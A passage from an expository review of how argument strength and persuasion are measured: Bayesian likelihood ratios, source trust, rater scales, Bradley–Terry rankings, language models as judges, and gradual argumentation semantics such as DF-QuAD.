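Such disagreement is common. Suppose the model's leaflet reports that cycling injuries fell in a neighbouring town after it built a cycle lane. Ana thinks the probability that the leaflet would contain such a report is 0.6 if lanes reduce injuries and 0.2 if they don't, so her likelihood ratio is 3. Her neighbour thinks campaigners can always find a town where injuries happened to fall, and puts the second probability at 0.5. His likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the report should barely change his belief. They could disagree in this way even if they had started with the same opinion of cycle lanes.

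The likelihood ratio can also depend on prior beliefs about things other than the claim. "The drug is harmless" covers several possibilities, and the probability of a toxic result if the drug is harmless is an average over them. Suppose a harmless drug gives a toxic result 5% of the time with clean equipment and 55% with contaminated equipment. If 10% of laboratories have contaminated equipment, the average is 10% and the likelihood ratio is 9. If 30% do, the average is 20% and the likelihood ratio is 4.5. People who disagree about how common contamination is will therefore disagree about how strong the evidence is, even if they agree on how likely the drug is to be harmless.

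Critics of the Bayesian account object that nobody has such exact numbers for everyday claims. Hahn and Oaksford reply that the numbers needn't be exact. One can use a five-value scale, from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain", and check whether the conclusion changes when the inputs do. This is sensible advice, but small rounding errors can change the likelihood ratio a lot. If the probability of the evidence is 0.05 if the claim is false, and the scale rounds it up to 0.1, the likelihood ratio halves.

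If a reader is already certain of some evidence, that evidence has a probability of 1 whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. A paragraph that reminds a reader of three facts she already knew, and arranges them so that she sees what follows, would count as having no strength, even if it changed her mind.

### The dispute over conditionals

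The premise in the town's leaflet could be a fact, as above, or a conditional, such as "injuries will fall if the town builds the lane." Pfeifer argues that confirmation measures cannot handle arguments with conditional premises.

1. The basic test of confirmation is whether the conclusion is more probable given the premises than it was before.
2. Everyday arguments often have a conditional, an "if" sentence, among their premises.
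3. To apply the test, one must therefore combine the conditional with the other premises and ask how probable the conclusion is, supposing that the combination is true.
4. If the conditional expresses a conditional probability, ordinary logic doesn't define its combination with "the town will build it", and there is no agreed general theory of what it means to suppose a conditional probability true.
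5. If it is the material conditional of elementary logic, the combination is well defined, but the conclusion then has a probability of 1 given the premises, however improbable the premises are.

Conditioning on premises means treating them as certain, so even an argument with an implausible premise can score highly. "If the mayor sneezes today, injuries will fall; the mayor will sneeze today; so injuries will fall" has the same form as the cycle-lane argument. For a reader who starts at 0.5, both arguments have a difference of 0.5, the largest possible. Pfeifer concludes that confirmation measures are unsuitable when we want to represent an argument's conditionals explicitly, but allows that they may be suitable when we don't.

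A Bayesian can reply that we shouldn't condition on the conditional itself. Hahn and Oaksford treated an "if" premise this way before Pfeifer raised the objection. In their example, the sentence "If drug A were toxic, it would produce toxic effects in legitimate tests" supplies the test's sensitivity, which is the probability of a toxic effect given a toxic drug. The reader learns only the test results, and nobody disputes what it means to condition on those.

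The cycle-lane argument can be scored the same way. Suppose Ana thinks that injuries have a 0.8 probability of falling with a lane and 0.2 without one, and that the town has a 0.5 probability of building the lane. Her belief that injuries will fall is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.5. The model's text then persuades her that the council has found the money, which raises her probability for the lane to 0.9. Her belief that injuries will fall should now be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. This is Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for updating beliefs after learning something without becoming certain of it. The rule assumes that the news leaves her two conditional probabilities unchanged. The mayor's sneeze scores zero because injuries are equally likely to fall whether or not the mayor sneezes.

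The drawback of this reply is that it requires a value for the probability that injuries fall *without* a lane, here 0.2, which Pfeifer's score leaves unspecified.

The reply also doesn't cover texts that try to convince people of the conditional itself, as when Ana reads for the first time that lanes reduce injuries. It assumes that the reader already accepts the conditional and learns the other premise. Pfeifer cites a 2012 proposal by the philosopher Igor Douven for how people should learn conditional information, and describes the general problem as deep and unsettled. A practical way around it is to condition on the fact that the text *asserts* the conditional. "The leaflet claims that lanes reduce injuries" is an ordinary statement that is either true or false, and we can ask how likely the leaflet would be to make this claim if lanes did reduce injuries and if they didn't. The answer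 depends mostly on how much we trust the leaflet.

### How far to trust the source

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, add trust to the Bayesian account. They distinguish the evidence from a source's report of it, and let the probability of the report depend both on whether the claim is true and on whether the source is reliable. Write R for "the source reports the evidence". Then

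P(R given H) = P(R given H, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(R given H, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

and the same formula with not-H gives the other half of the likelihood ratio. Source and content therefore combine into a single likelihood ratio, which one can use like any other.

Suppose Ana reads about the drug test on a blog that she thinks has a 50% chance of being reliable. If the blog is reliable, it reports the result correctly. If it isn't, it reports a toxic effect half the time, whatever the test found. The probability that it reports a toxic effect is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.7, if the drug is toxic, and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.3, if it is harmless. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.3. If Ana's prior belief was 0.2, it should rise to 0.37 instead of 0.69.

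Even if the test never made a mistake, the blog's report would have a likelihood ratio of only 3, which would raise Ana's belief to 0.43. Hahn and colleagues point out that a source's partial reliability limits how far its evidence can change belief, however strong the evidence sounds.

A language model instructed to argue that the drug is toxic is a worse source than the blog. When it is unreliable, it reports a toxic effect every time rather than half the time, which lowers the likelihood ratio to about 1.7. This discount applies to facts that readers have to take on trust, but not to steps of reasoning that they can check for themselves.

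A source's omissions can also affect belief. Hahn and colleagues describe research on faint praise, in which a reference letter that says only that James is punctual and polite can lower belief that he is suitable for a university place. The statement is positive, but an expert referee who had something better to say would probably have said it. The same statement should have little or no effect coming from someone who wouldn't know about his academic ability.

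The effect of a good source should depend on the content of the message, because reliability multiplies the evidence instead of adding a fixed bonus. Hahn and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues about topics such as the safety of a new drug. In the drug dialogue, one speaker cited either one or fifty experiments that had found no side effects, and had read about them in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced the other speaker should be, from 0 to 10. More experiments and a better source each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects.

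In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates reported their own belief that an energy drink called Fizz would give them energy, before and after reading a message about it. The message offered test results, praise from athletes, or remarks about the bubbles and the name, and it came from either a consumer watchdog or a spam email. The source made a significant difference only for the athletes' praise. This is compatible with the account, since a good source can add little to very weak evidence, and strong evidence can bring readers close to their limit of belief from either source. But the account allows a better source to make more difference to strong messages in one case and less in another, which makes it hard to refute with 20 students per condition. Predicting the size of each change in advance would be a stricter test.

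### Emails edited by ChatGPT

In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (2025), Karabelnicoff and Madsen made numerical predictions of this sort for text that people thought a language model had helped to write. They recruited 308 people in full-time office jobs in Britain, the United States and Canada. They removed 33 for incomplete answers, 35 for failing attention checks and 8 for being completely certain at the start, since Bayes' theorem never changes a belief of exactly 0 or 1. This left 232 people.

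Each participant read four email exchanges at a fictional marketing agency, in which one employee asked a colleague for advice. The colleague was either reliable (helpful and knowledgeable) or unreliable, and the advice was either strong (backed by data) or weak (based on personal opinion). Every participant saw all four combinations. For half of the participants, the colleague's emails ended with "(Edited by ChatGPT)". People had written all the emails, so the study tested the effect of the label, not of ChatGPT's writing. Before and after reading each exchange, participants rated how likely the employee was to follow the advice, from 0 to 100.

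Karabelnicoff and Madsen based their predictions on a pilot in which 70 other people rated the sources and the arguments. They used these ratings to estimate how likely the colleague's message was if the employee would follow the advice, and how likely it was if the employee wouldn't. Both estimates were averaged over strong and weak arguments and over reliable and unreliable sources. They then used Bayes' theorem to calculate a predicted posterior answer from each prior answer.

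The change in belief was about 21 points higher when the colleague was reliable rather than unreliable, and about 19 points higher when the argument was strong rather than weak. The ChatGPT label lowered it by about 7 points. Source reliability and argument strength reinforced each other, as the theory predicts, and the label did not detectably change the effect of either. Among those who saw the label, people with more positive attitudes to AI reported larger increases in belief.

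The predicted and observed answers were closely related, with an R² of 0.865 for the unlabelled emails and 0.856 for the labelled ones. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that a straight line through the predictions accounts for. Karabelnicoff and Madsen take this as evidence that the Bayesian model predicts belief change well. It does show that the predictions rose and fell with the answers, but it doesn't show that they were accurate, because adding 7 points to every prediction would leave R² unchanged. The formula has no term for the ChatGPT label, yet it fit about as well in the group where the label lowered people's answers.

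The label seems to have weakened strong and weak arguments by about the same amount, which is a small puzzle for the theory. If people trusted a colleague less for using ChatGPT, that would count as lower reliability in the model, and the label should have weakened strong arguments more. The study may have been too small to detect a modest difference, or the label may work in a way unrelated to evidence, such as making the colleague seem lazy.

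Two features of the design limit what it shows about persuasion. Participants predicted whether someone else would take the advice in the emails, which were not meant to convince the participants themselves. The formula's inputs also came from human ratings of the same arguments, so the method still involved the expense of asking people.

### Readers who don't follow the rule

A likelihood ratio measures how far an argument should move a reader's belief. It matches the argument's actual effect only if readers update as Bayes' theorem requires. Experiments on fallacies, including those in *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007), suggest that people can tell strong and weak versions of the same form of argument apart, largely as the theory predicts. But participants in many such experiments are asked how convinced someone else should be, and people may be better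 at judging that than at adjusting their own beliefs to match. Hahn and colleagues also cite research in which mood, physical arousal and distraction changed how persuasive a message was, and the formula includes none of these.

Older research found that people's beliefs typically move less than they should, classically in experiments where participants watch someone draw coloured chips from a bag. Suppose the bag is equally likely to contain 80% or 20% red chips, and the experimenter puts each chip back before drawing again. One red chip has a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise belief that the bag is mostly red from 0.5 to 0.8. A second should raise it to 0.94.

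Hahn and colleagues suggest that these people may have been more rational than they looked. Experimenters often chose the supposedly random chips in advance, and a participant who suspected this should have discounted the evidence, just as Ana discounts the blog. The explanation is plausible, and another group has explained some apparently irrational behaviour by adding a term for trust to the Bayesian model. But if researchers can explain any small change in belief by assuming distrust, the theory no longer predicts how far anyone's belief will move unless they measure the distrust separately.

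Under-reaction may not matter to someone who only wants to rank a model's drafts. If readers give every draft half the weight it deserves, the draft with the highest likelihood ratio will still move a given reader most. The ranking fails if the shortfall varies from draft to draft, which could easily happen if one draft is so dull that people stop reading carefully.

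## Scores given by human raters and by language models

To calculate a probability bound or a likelihood ratio for a leaflet, someone must first pick out its claims and evidence. Human raters can skip that step and judge the whole leaflet, including its tone and rhetorical questions. Researchers increasingly ask language models to do the same.

Several kinds of evidence can support argument-strength ratings. If raters agree with one another, they are at least responding to something they can all see in the text. If a language model agrees with the raters, a developer may be able to use the model instead of paying raters. If ratings correlate with an outcome, such as how far other readers accept the claim, they may be evidence of persuasion.

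### The perceived argument strength scale

Psychologists long measured an argument's strength by *thought-listing*, in which participants read a message and write down the thoughts it prompted. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo called a message strong if these thoughts were mostly favourable. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) repeats Daniel O'Keefe's objection that if a "strong" message failed to persuade attentive readers, researchers would not conclude that their theory of persuasion was wrong, because they could say the message had not been strong. If strength means whatever produces a favourable reaction, the claim that strong arguments produce such reactions is true by definition.

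Thought-listing is also slow, and someone has to decide which thoughts count as favourable. Zhao, Strasser and colleagues (2011), in *A Measure of Perceived Argument Strength*, replaced it with nine questions, which they tested on anti-smoking and anti-drug adverts. Five of the questions are about the reason the message gives: whether it is believable, convincing, important, strong, and likely to help the reader's friends. The other four are about the reader: how confident the message made her feel, whether it prompted favourable thoughts, whether it prompted unfavourable ones, and how far she agrees with it.

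Prior belief affects the score through the questions about the reader. Suppose Ana and her neighbour both think the leaflet's reasoning is middling, and give 3 out of 5 on the first five questions. Ana already expected injuries to fall, so she answers 5 on the other four (counting few unfavourable thoughts as a high score). Her neighbour did not expect this and answers 2. Ana's average is 3.9 and her neighbour's is 2.6, although they judge the reasoning alike and neither has changed their mind.

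Earlier studies found that people who gave higher scores on the scale also had more favourable attitudes to what the message recommended. Part of that correlation is built in, because one of the scale's nine questions is about agreement. Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022) tested the scale more rigorously in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*. They wrote arguments for 24 policy claims that few people would have strong feelings about, such as building a skate park in another city. Each argument had four versions, which differed in how desirable the promised result was and how good the evidence was that it would happen.

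The 121 participants, all from the Netherlands, said how far they accepted eight of the claims, rated the arguments for eight others under time pressure, and answered the nine questions about the remaining eight. The nine-question scale was good at separating better versions from worse ones and at predicting acceptance, while the ratings made under time pressure were not valid. No participant both rated an argument and reported how far they accepted its claim, so the link can't come from one person's opinion influencing both answers. Hornikx and colleagues measured acceptance only after people had read the arguments, so the scores can't be compared with how far each person's views moved.

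### Choosing between two texts

One rater's 4 may be another's 3. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing raters two texts and asking which is better, which people also find easier. To turn many such choices into one score per text, they often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each text a positive score, written γ (gamma), and makes the probability that a rater prefers text i to text j

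P(i preferred to j) = γᵢ ÷ (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Suppose a language model writes three drafts about the cycle lane. Thirty raters compare draft A with draft B, and 20 prefer A. Another 30 compare B with C, and 20 prefer B. The formula gives a probability of two-thirds in both cases only if A's score is twice B's and B's is twice C's. If C scores 1, then B scores 2 and A scores 4. The formula then predicts that A would beat C with a probability of 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, although nobody has compared A with C.

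Raters need to compare only enough pairs of drafts to link every draft to the others. This saves a lot of work when there are many drafts, since forty drafts make 780 pairs.

The scores have no zero point, because the formula depends only on their ratios. Three bad drafts could score 4, 2 and 1, and so could three excellent ones, so a high score doesn't mean that a text would persuade anyone.

The formula also assumes that all the drafts fit on a single scale. If 30 more raters compared C with A, and 20 of them preferred C, each draft would have won 30 of its 60 comparisons. All three scores would be equal, even though most raters preferred the same draft in each pair. This could happen if A had the best evidence, B the clearest writing and C the most moving story, and raters judged each pair by its most obvious difference.

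### How far raters agree

Raters can agree fairly well about which text *sounds* more persuasive. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) used GPT-4 and two other models to rewrite short texts, such as headlines, chat messages and excerpts from debates, in more or less persuasive language. Three people compared each of the 2,697 rewrites with its original and said which used more persuasive language and by how much. Their agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

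That figure is probably higher than untrained readers would reach. All the raters had degrees in the arts or humanities, and Pauli and colleagues redid 15.9% of the annotations, replacing sets of answers that failed attention checks or matched the other raters' too poorly. Raters nearly always noticed when the models had toned a text down, but when the models had tried to strengthen posts from ChangeMyView, the raters' choices showed no agreement with which version was supposed to be stronger. Those posts were the texts in the collection most like ordinary arguments between people who disagree.

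Pauli and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict the average human score for a pair of texts. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the raters' averages, compared with 0.388 for predictions from the texts' lengths alone. They used the trained model to show that a Llama model in the role of a tabloid journalist made texts sound more persuasive even when told only to paraphrase them. But they say they are measuring a style of writing, not whether the persuasion succeeds.

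People agree less when asked about their own reaction. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, asked five people per pair which of two texts they found more convincing, with "equally convincing" as a third option. In each of the five datasets, all five people gave the same answer for at most 16% of pairs. At least three agreed for between 62% and 85% of pairs, depending on the dataset. If five people picked among the three answers at random, at least three would agree 63% of the time.

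### Language models as judges

In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested language models on online debates that came with people's votes and some facts about the voters. The models did about as well as humans at telling strong arguments from weak ones, predicting a person's stance, and predicting whether an argument would appeal to a particular person. Combining several models' predictions gave better results than humans did. How impressive this is depends on how well people can guess what convinces strangers.

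Later work had models judge arguments from the viewpoints of several personas, or rank explanations in medicine. The broadest comparison so far is by Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, who tested 12 models that anyone can download. The arguments, 1,271 in all, came from an online debate portal and covered 20 topics. Crowd workers had already compared 13,952 pairs, about a third of all the possible pairs on the same topic. Ocampo and colleagues gave the models the same pairs and asked which argument was better on each of three dimensions:

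- *logical* quality: whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion
- *rhetorical* quality: whether the argument could persuade its audience, through credibility, emotion, clarity, tone and arrangement
- *dialectical* quality: whether the argument helps to resolve the disagreement

A model could answer A, B or "tie". Ocampo and colleagues ran every comparison three times, took the majority answer, and used the Bradley–Terry model to rank the arguments. They tried three prompts: the question alone, the question with three examples of human choices, and the question with guidance on what to consider. The table shows results averaged over the three dimensions. The rank correlation compares the language model's ranking with the human one.

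| Judge | Same choice as the crowd worker | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, with examples | 52.9% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, bare question | 50.8% | 0.47 |
| Always choosing the first argument | 46.9% | 0.12 |
| Mistral-22B, with examples | 42.7% | −0.05 |
| Random guessing | 35.8% | −0.01 |
| Mistral-7B, bare question | 26.9% | 0.23 |

The best model, Llama-70B, matched the crowd workers only six percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the first argument. But it ranked the arguments much better than that rule, which gives almost no information about which arguments are good. Llama-70B would therefore be more useful for ranking a large set of drafts than its 52.9% agreement suggests, and less useful for judging a single pair than its correlation suggests.

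Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for the best model and call this moderate agreement. Kappa should be about 0 for random guessing, but they report 0.286, so 0.493 can't have its usual meaning. Comparing the percentages of agreement is simpler. Random guessing achieved 35.8%, and the best model scored 17 percentage points higher, which is about 27% of the 64-point gap between guessing and perfect agreement.

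Some models failed in ways that a single agreement figure does not show. Mistral-22B and Olmo2-7B tended to answer B regardless of the arguments. Since people preferred B in about 40% of pairs, both models matched human choices fairly often, but their rankings were worthless. Mistral-7B gave identical answers in all three runs but matched people less often than random guesses did, so a model's consistency does not show that it is right. The study's abstract describes the models as stable, with different labels in fewer than 7.75% of cases, but this counts only pairs for which all three runs gave different answers. With examples in the prompt, Mistral-22B gave the same answer in all three runs for only 35% of pairs.

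Llama-70B's correlation with the human rankings was almost the same for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality (0.48, 0.49 and 0.46). Ocampo and colleagues conclude that no dimension was harder than the others. The similar correlations could also mean that the models, the crowd workers or both judged all three dimensions by the same overall impression. The prompts had no instruction to ignore the other two dimensions, and Ocampo and colleagues accept that a model might score confident phrasing higher when judging logic. If so, a model's "logical quality" score would be closer to judged persuasiveness than to strength.

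It is unclear how much of the disagreement came from model error, because only one crowd worker judged each pair. Nobody knows how often a second worker would have made the same choice, and no model can be expected to match people better than they match each other. The models' scores were similar. Qwen2.5-72B's had a correlation of 0.83 with Llama-70B's, far higher than either had with the human scores. A developer who checks one model's ratings against another's could easily mistake this agreement for accuracy. Ocampo and colleagues also note that newer models may do better than the ones they tested.

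### What else moves the ratings

Chen and Eger used a language model to vary how emotional an argument is while keeping its content the same. They took 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, each pairing an emotional argument with a plain one for the same side. GPT-4o then toned down the emotional argument and added emotion to the plain one. Other raters gave a sample of these rewrites an average of 4.5 out of 5 for how closely their content matched the originals. If an argument ranks above the other in its pair but falls below it once toned down, the emotion was probably helping it.

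The change in emotion made no difference to which argument people found more convincing in 54% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of eight percentage points. In arguments from an online portal, it helped and hurt in about 18% of cases each. In a set of German arguments about subjects such as health and finance, where readers may have wanted facts, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%.

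The difference between how often emotion helps an argument and how often it hurts is more informative than the share of unchanged choices. People who judge a close pair twice will sometimes contradict themselves, and these changes should go in both directions about equally, as they do for the online portal. When one argument is far better than its rival, it will win with or without emotion, so the choice will stay the same.

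Chen and Eger gave the same comparisons to 11 language models. As with people, emotion usually made no difference to the models' choices, and for all but one model it helped more often than it hurt. But the models did not react to the same pairs as people did. Their scores for predicting individual human judgements ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, where guessing among three answers gives about 0.33. The overall percentages alone therefore make the models look like much better substitutes for human raters than they are.

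In a 2026 experiment with 395 students, arguments that appealed to positive emotions scored higher on the nine-question scale than arguments that appealed to negative emotions or to none. Chen and Eger cite earlier work in which joy and pride made arguments more convincing and anger made them less so. The students also gave higher scores when they were personally involved in the topic. Some of that effect may come from the scale itself, since one of its questions is about how important the reason is.

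Ratings of a text also depend on what else the rater has read. In *The Challenge of Debunking Health Misinformation in Dynamic Social Media Conversations*, people who saw only one account's misleading arguments about face masks rated their strength 2.75 on average, compared with 1.95 among those who also saw a correction. The lower rating isn't necessarily a bias, because a good rebuttal is a reason to think less of an argument. But ratings from people who read an argument on its own may not hold on a forum where others reply.

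A developer also can't score a text by adding up the ratings of its separate arguments. *The paradox of argument strength* describes two experiments that combined a strong argument with weaker ones. The weaker arguments added to the strong one's effect in the first experiment but diluted it in the second. The suggested explanation is that the weak arguments in the first experiment were not weak enough to dilute the strong one, since raters put them only 0.78 points below it, compared with 1.31 points in the second. Adding mediocre arguments to a strong one might therefore make a model's text either more or less persuasive.

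*Measures of Argument Strength* (Youk, Malik and colleagues, 2024) relates text features that programs extracted from 7,961 real debates to 42,716 judgements of how persuasive the two sides were. The judgements came from people, not from a formal calculation of which arguments survive attack. The side that people judged more convincing tended to cite more sources, use more varied and abstract words, and give fewer specific quantities. People also found arguments more persuasive when the moral values in them were similar to their own.

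The result about quantities shows how far judged persuasiveness can depart from strength. Changing "injuries fell from 42 to 29" to "injuries fell sharply" in a leaflet removes evidence, but on these findings it would, if anything, raise the leaflet's predicted score. The actual score might not rise, because Youk and colleagues observed existing debates rather than rewriting them, and skilled debaters may use fewer numbers but win for other reasons. The study's more than 40,000 judgements are good evidence that features of a text can predict ratings, but they don't show that the raters changed their minds.

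### Why agreement on ratings doesn't show persuasion

Suppose the campaign for the cycle lane has two leaflets. The first is lively and repeats facts everyone in town already knows. The second is dull and reports that the council won a road-safety grant last week. Fifty raters all find the first more convincing, and a language model trained on their choices picks it every time. The campaign then delivers each leaflet to 500 homes chosen at random and asks people how likely it is that injuries will fall. The average answer is 0.60 in homes that received no leaflet, 0.61 in homes that received the first, and 0.68 in homes that received the second.

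The raters judged the lively leaflet more convincing, which was accurate for people who already believed what it said. The leaflet changed almost no one's mind, but the ratings would have been the same if it had changed the mind of everyone in town, so no measure of agreement calculated from them could have shown this.

Scores can also mislead when raters disagree. If half the raters prefer a draft about safety and half prefer one about cost, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two drafts equal scores, even though each might be very persuasive to half the town.

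A model's scores can correlate positively with human ratings, and human ratings with attitudes, without the model's scores correlating positively with attitudes. Llama-70B's correlation with the human scores was 0.47, and the meta-analysis of persuasive messages described earlier found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes. If both figures held for the same set of texts, the correlation between the model's scores and attitudes could be anything from −0.61 to almost 1. The most natural guess is the product of the two, about 0.19, but that assumes the model's errors are unrelated to what changes readers' attitudes. Even a scorer that tracked ratings as closely as the one Pauli and colleagues trained, with a correlation of 0.845, could have a correlation with attitudes as low as −0.14. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add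 up to more than 1, and here they add up to about 0.88.

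## Strength computed from how arguments attack and support each other

People who read a leaflet may also hear its opponents' arguments, which a rating of the leaflet alone leaves out. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence, model the whole dispute as a network. Each node is an argument, and each link shows that one argument attacks or supports another. Every argument has a *base score* between 0 and 1, which is its strength before any attacks or support are counted. A rule called a gradual semantics then revises the scores based on the links.

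### Working through one rule

Suppose the claim that injuries will fall has a base score of 0.5. One argument supports it, "The lane will keep bikes away from lorries", with a base score of 0.7. Another attacks it, "Most injuries happen at junctions, where the lane stops", with a base score of 0.4. Under a common rule called DF-QuAD, the claim moves part of the way from its base score towards 1. The fraction is the support minus the attack, which is 0.3 here:

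strength = 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.65

If the attack is stronger than the support, the claim's strength moves towards 0 instead. Swapping the two scores would give 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.35.

Supporters and attackers can have their own attackers, so the calculation starts with the arguments farthest from the claim and works towards it. Suppose someone replies that the plan includes separate traffic lights for bikes at junctions, and this reply has a base score of 0.5. The reply lowers the strength of the junction argument from 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, which raises the strength of the claim to 0.75. A text can therefore gain strength by answering an objection as well as by adding a reason.

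When a claim has several supporters, DF-QuAD multiplies the amounts by which they fall short of 1 and subtracts the product from 1. Two supporters at 0.7 each fall short by 0.3, so their combined support is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91. Ten supporters at 0.3 have a combined support of 0.97, more than a single excellent argument at 0.9. This favours a language model, which can produce ten mediocre reasons in seconds. An extra supporter can never lower a score under DF-QuAD, but readers may react differently. In one of the earlier experiments on combined arguments, weaker arguments diluted the effect of a strong one. DF-QuAD also counts a reason twice if it appears in two different wordings, unless someone merges the duplicates first.

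The choice of rule can change how claims rank. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* uses a rule called Quadratic Energy, which squares the difference between support and attack, so a small difference has very little effect. It gives the cycle-lane claim a strength of about 0.54, compared with 0.65 under DF-QuAD. A claim with a base score of 0.6 and no attackers or supporters stays at 0.6 under both rules, so the cycle-lane claim ranks above it under DF-QuAD but below it under Quadratic Energy.

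DF-QuAD doesn't follow Bayes' theorem, so a claim's base score and final strength can't be read as a reader's prior and posterior beliefs. The arguments about lorries and junctions raise the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.65, and would raise it from 0.1 to 0.37. As changes in belief, these would require likelihood ratios of 1.9 and 5.3, although the evidence is the same.

### Base scores from a language model

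The simplest way to get base scores is to ask a language model for them. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* tested this in a system that writes arguments for and against a claim, scores them, applies DF-QuAD, and labels the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5. It compared asking directly with three more complicated methods, which have the model write ten versions of an argument and measure how well they agree. Asking directly was the most accurate method in 25 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and setup, and was never significantly worse than the best. The three models were all small, and the researchers ran each combination only once.

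The claim needs a base score too. With prompted scores for the arguments, GPT-4o-mini classified 64% to 76% of claims correctly when every claim started at 0.5, and 71% to 82% when the model also supplied the claim's base score. That score evidently contained information that the model's arguments for and against the claim did not.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, train a model to assign base scores that bring the claim's final strength close to 1 for true claims, 0 for false ones and 0.5 for uncertain ones. Nobody has to label the individual arguments. Scores like these would suit a fact-checker, but scores that track truth well can still be a poor measure of persuasiveness, as with the story of the child knocked off a bicycle.

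Prompted scores also tend to bunch together, as they did in the debate from *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* mentioned earlier, which was about a carbon tax. To separate the arguments, the researchers also used the model's token probabilities, which are the probabilities it gives to each possible next word or part of a word. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate how probable the model finds each word of an argument, given the debate so far, and average these probabilities on a logarithmic scale.
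2. Rescale the averages so that the least expected argument in the debate gets 0 and the most expected gets 1.
3. Raise or lower each prompted score according to how far the argument's rescaled value is from the debate's mean.

Suppose an argument has a prompted score of 0.8 and a rescaled value of 0.9, in a debate where the mean is 0.6. Its new score is 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 − 0.6), or 1.04, which the method caps at 1. The least expected argument in the same debate has a rescaled value of 0, so with the same prompted score it would get 0.8 × (1 + 0 − 0.6), or 0.32.

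The researchers compared the two kinds of score on ten short debates they created. The averages were similar, at 0.76 for prompted scores and 0.74 for adjusted ones, but the standard deviation rose from 0.11 to 0.25. In the carbon-tax debate, a vague appeal to "the immediate economic reality" fell from 0.9 to 0.40, while the argument that the tax raises costs for households and firms rose from 0.8 to 0.92. The researchers call the wider distribution more meaningful. These two changes look sensible, but the rescaling almost guarantees a wider spread, because every debate must have one argument at 0 and another at 1 even if all its arguments are equally good. In this comparison, the researchers did not check either kind of score against human ratings of strength or against persuasion.

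Predictable wording is a doubtful sign of an argument's strength. News such as the council's road-safety grant is harder to predict than facts everyone already knows, but it is usually better evidence.

The evidence for using token probabilities to classify the *links* is better. People seldom attack their own arguments or support their opponents', so links of these kinds are probably errors. When the researchers simply prompted the model, 18% of the attacks it found were on the same speaker's arguments, and 15% of the supports were for another speaker's. With token probabilities, these figures fell to 7% and 1%. A link of the wrong kind moves the claim's score in the wrong direction. If a program mistook the junction argument for a supporter of the cycle-lane claim, the claim would score 0.91 instead of 0.65.

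### Winning a formal debate

Another approach uses no base scores and has two sides argue until one gives way. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* describes PERSUASIO, a platform built around a dialogue game that Prakken devised in 2006. Players can make a claim, ask why, give reasons, ask a question, concede or retract. The rules limit which moves can answer which, so a player asked "why?" must defend the claim or withdraw it. The platform also records everything each player is committed to. A player wins if the opponent concedes the player's opening claim or retracts their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a human is playing, the debate is a draw.

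The human players were 13 computer science undergraduates at the University of Liverpool. The model players were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three set-ups. In the basic set-up, the model wrote its replies directly. In the multi-agent set-up, it drafted many possible sentences and then chose the most persuasive ones in a separate step. The last set-up added examples retrieved from a database of political arguments. All 192 debates were about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, and each player was assigned to the left or the right. Models played each other in 144 debates, humans played models in 36, and humans played each other in 12. The students did not know whether an opponent was human.

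For the judged ranking, 3,234 people in Britain read pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the speaker with the more persuasive arguments. Seven people judged each of the 1,386 pairs, giving 9,702 judgements. The researchers turned both the judgements and the debate results into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows all nine model set-ups and three of the students.

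| Debater | Judged rank | Formal rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multi-agent with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, multi-agent | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, multi-agent with retrieval | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, multi-agent | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, basic | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, basic | 9 | 12 |
| Student whom raters ranked highest | 10 | 20 |
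| Student who led the formal ranking | 15 | 1 |
| Student whom raters ranked last | 22 | 10 |

Raters put all nine model set-ups above every student, but a student came first in the formal ranking, and students took five of its top ten places. The models still had a better average rank in the formal debates, 8 compared with 14 for the students.

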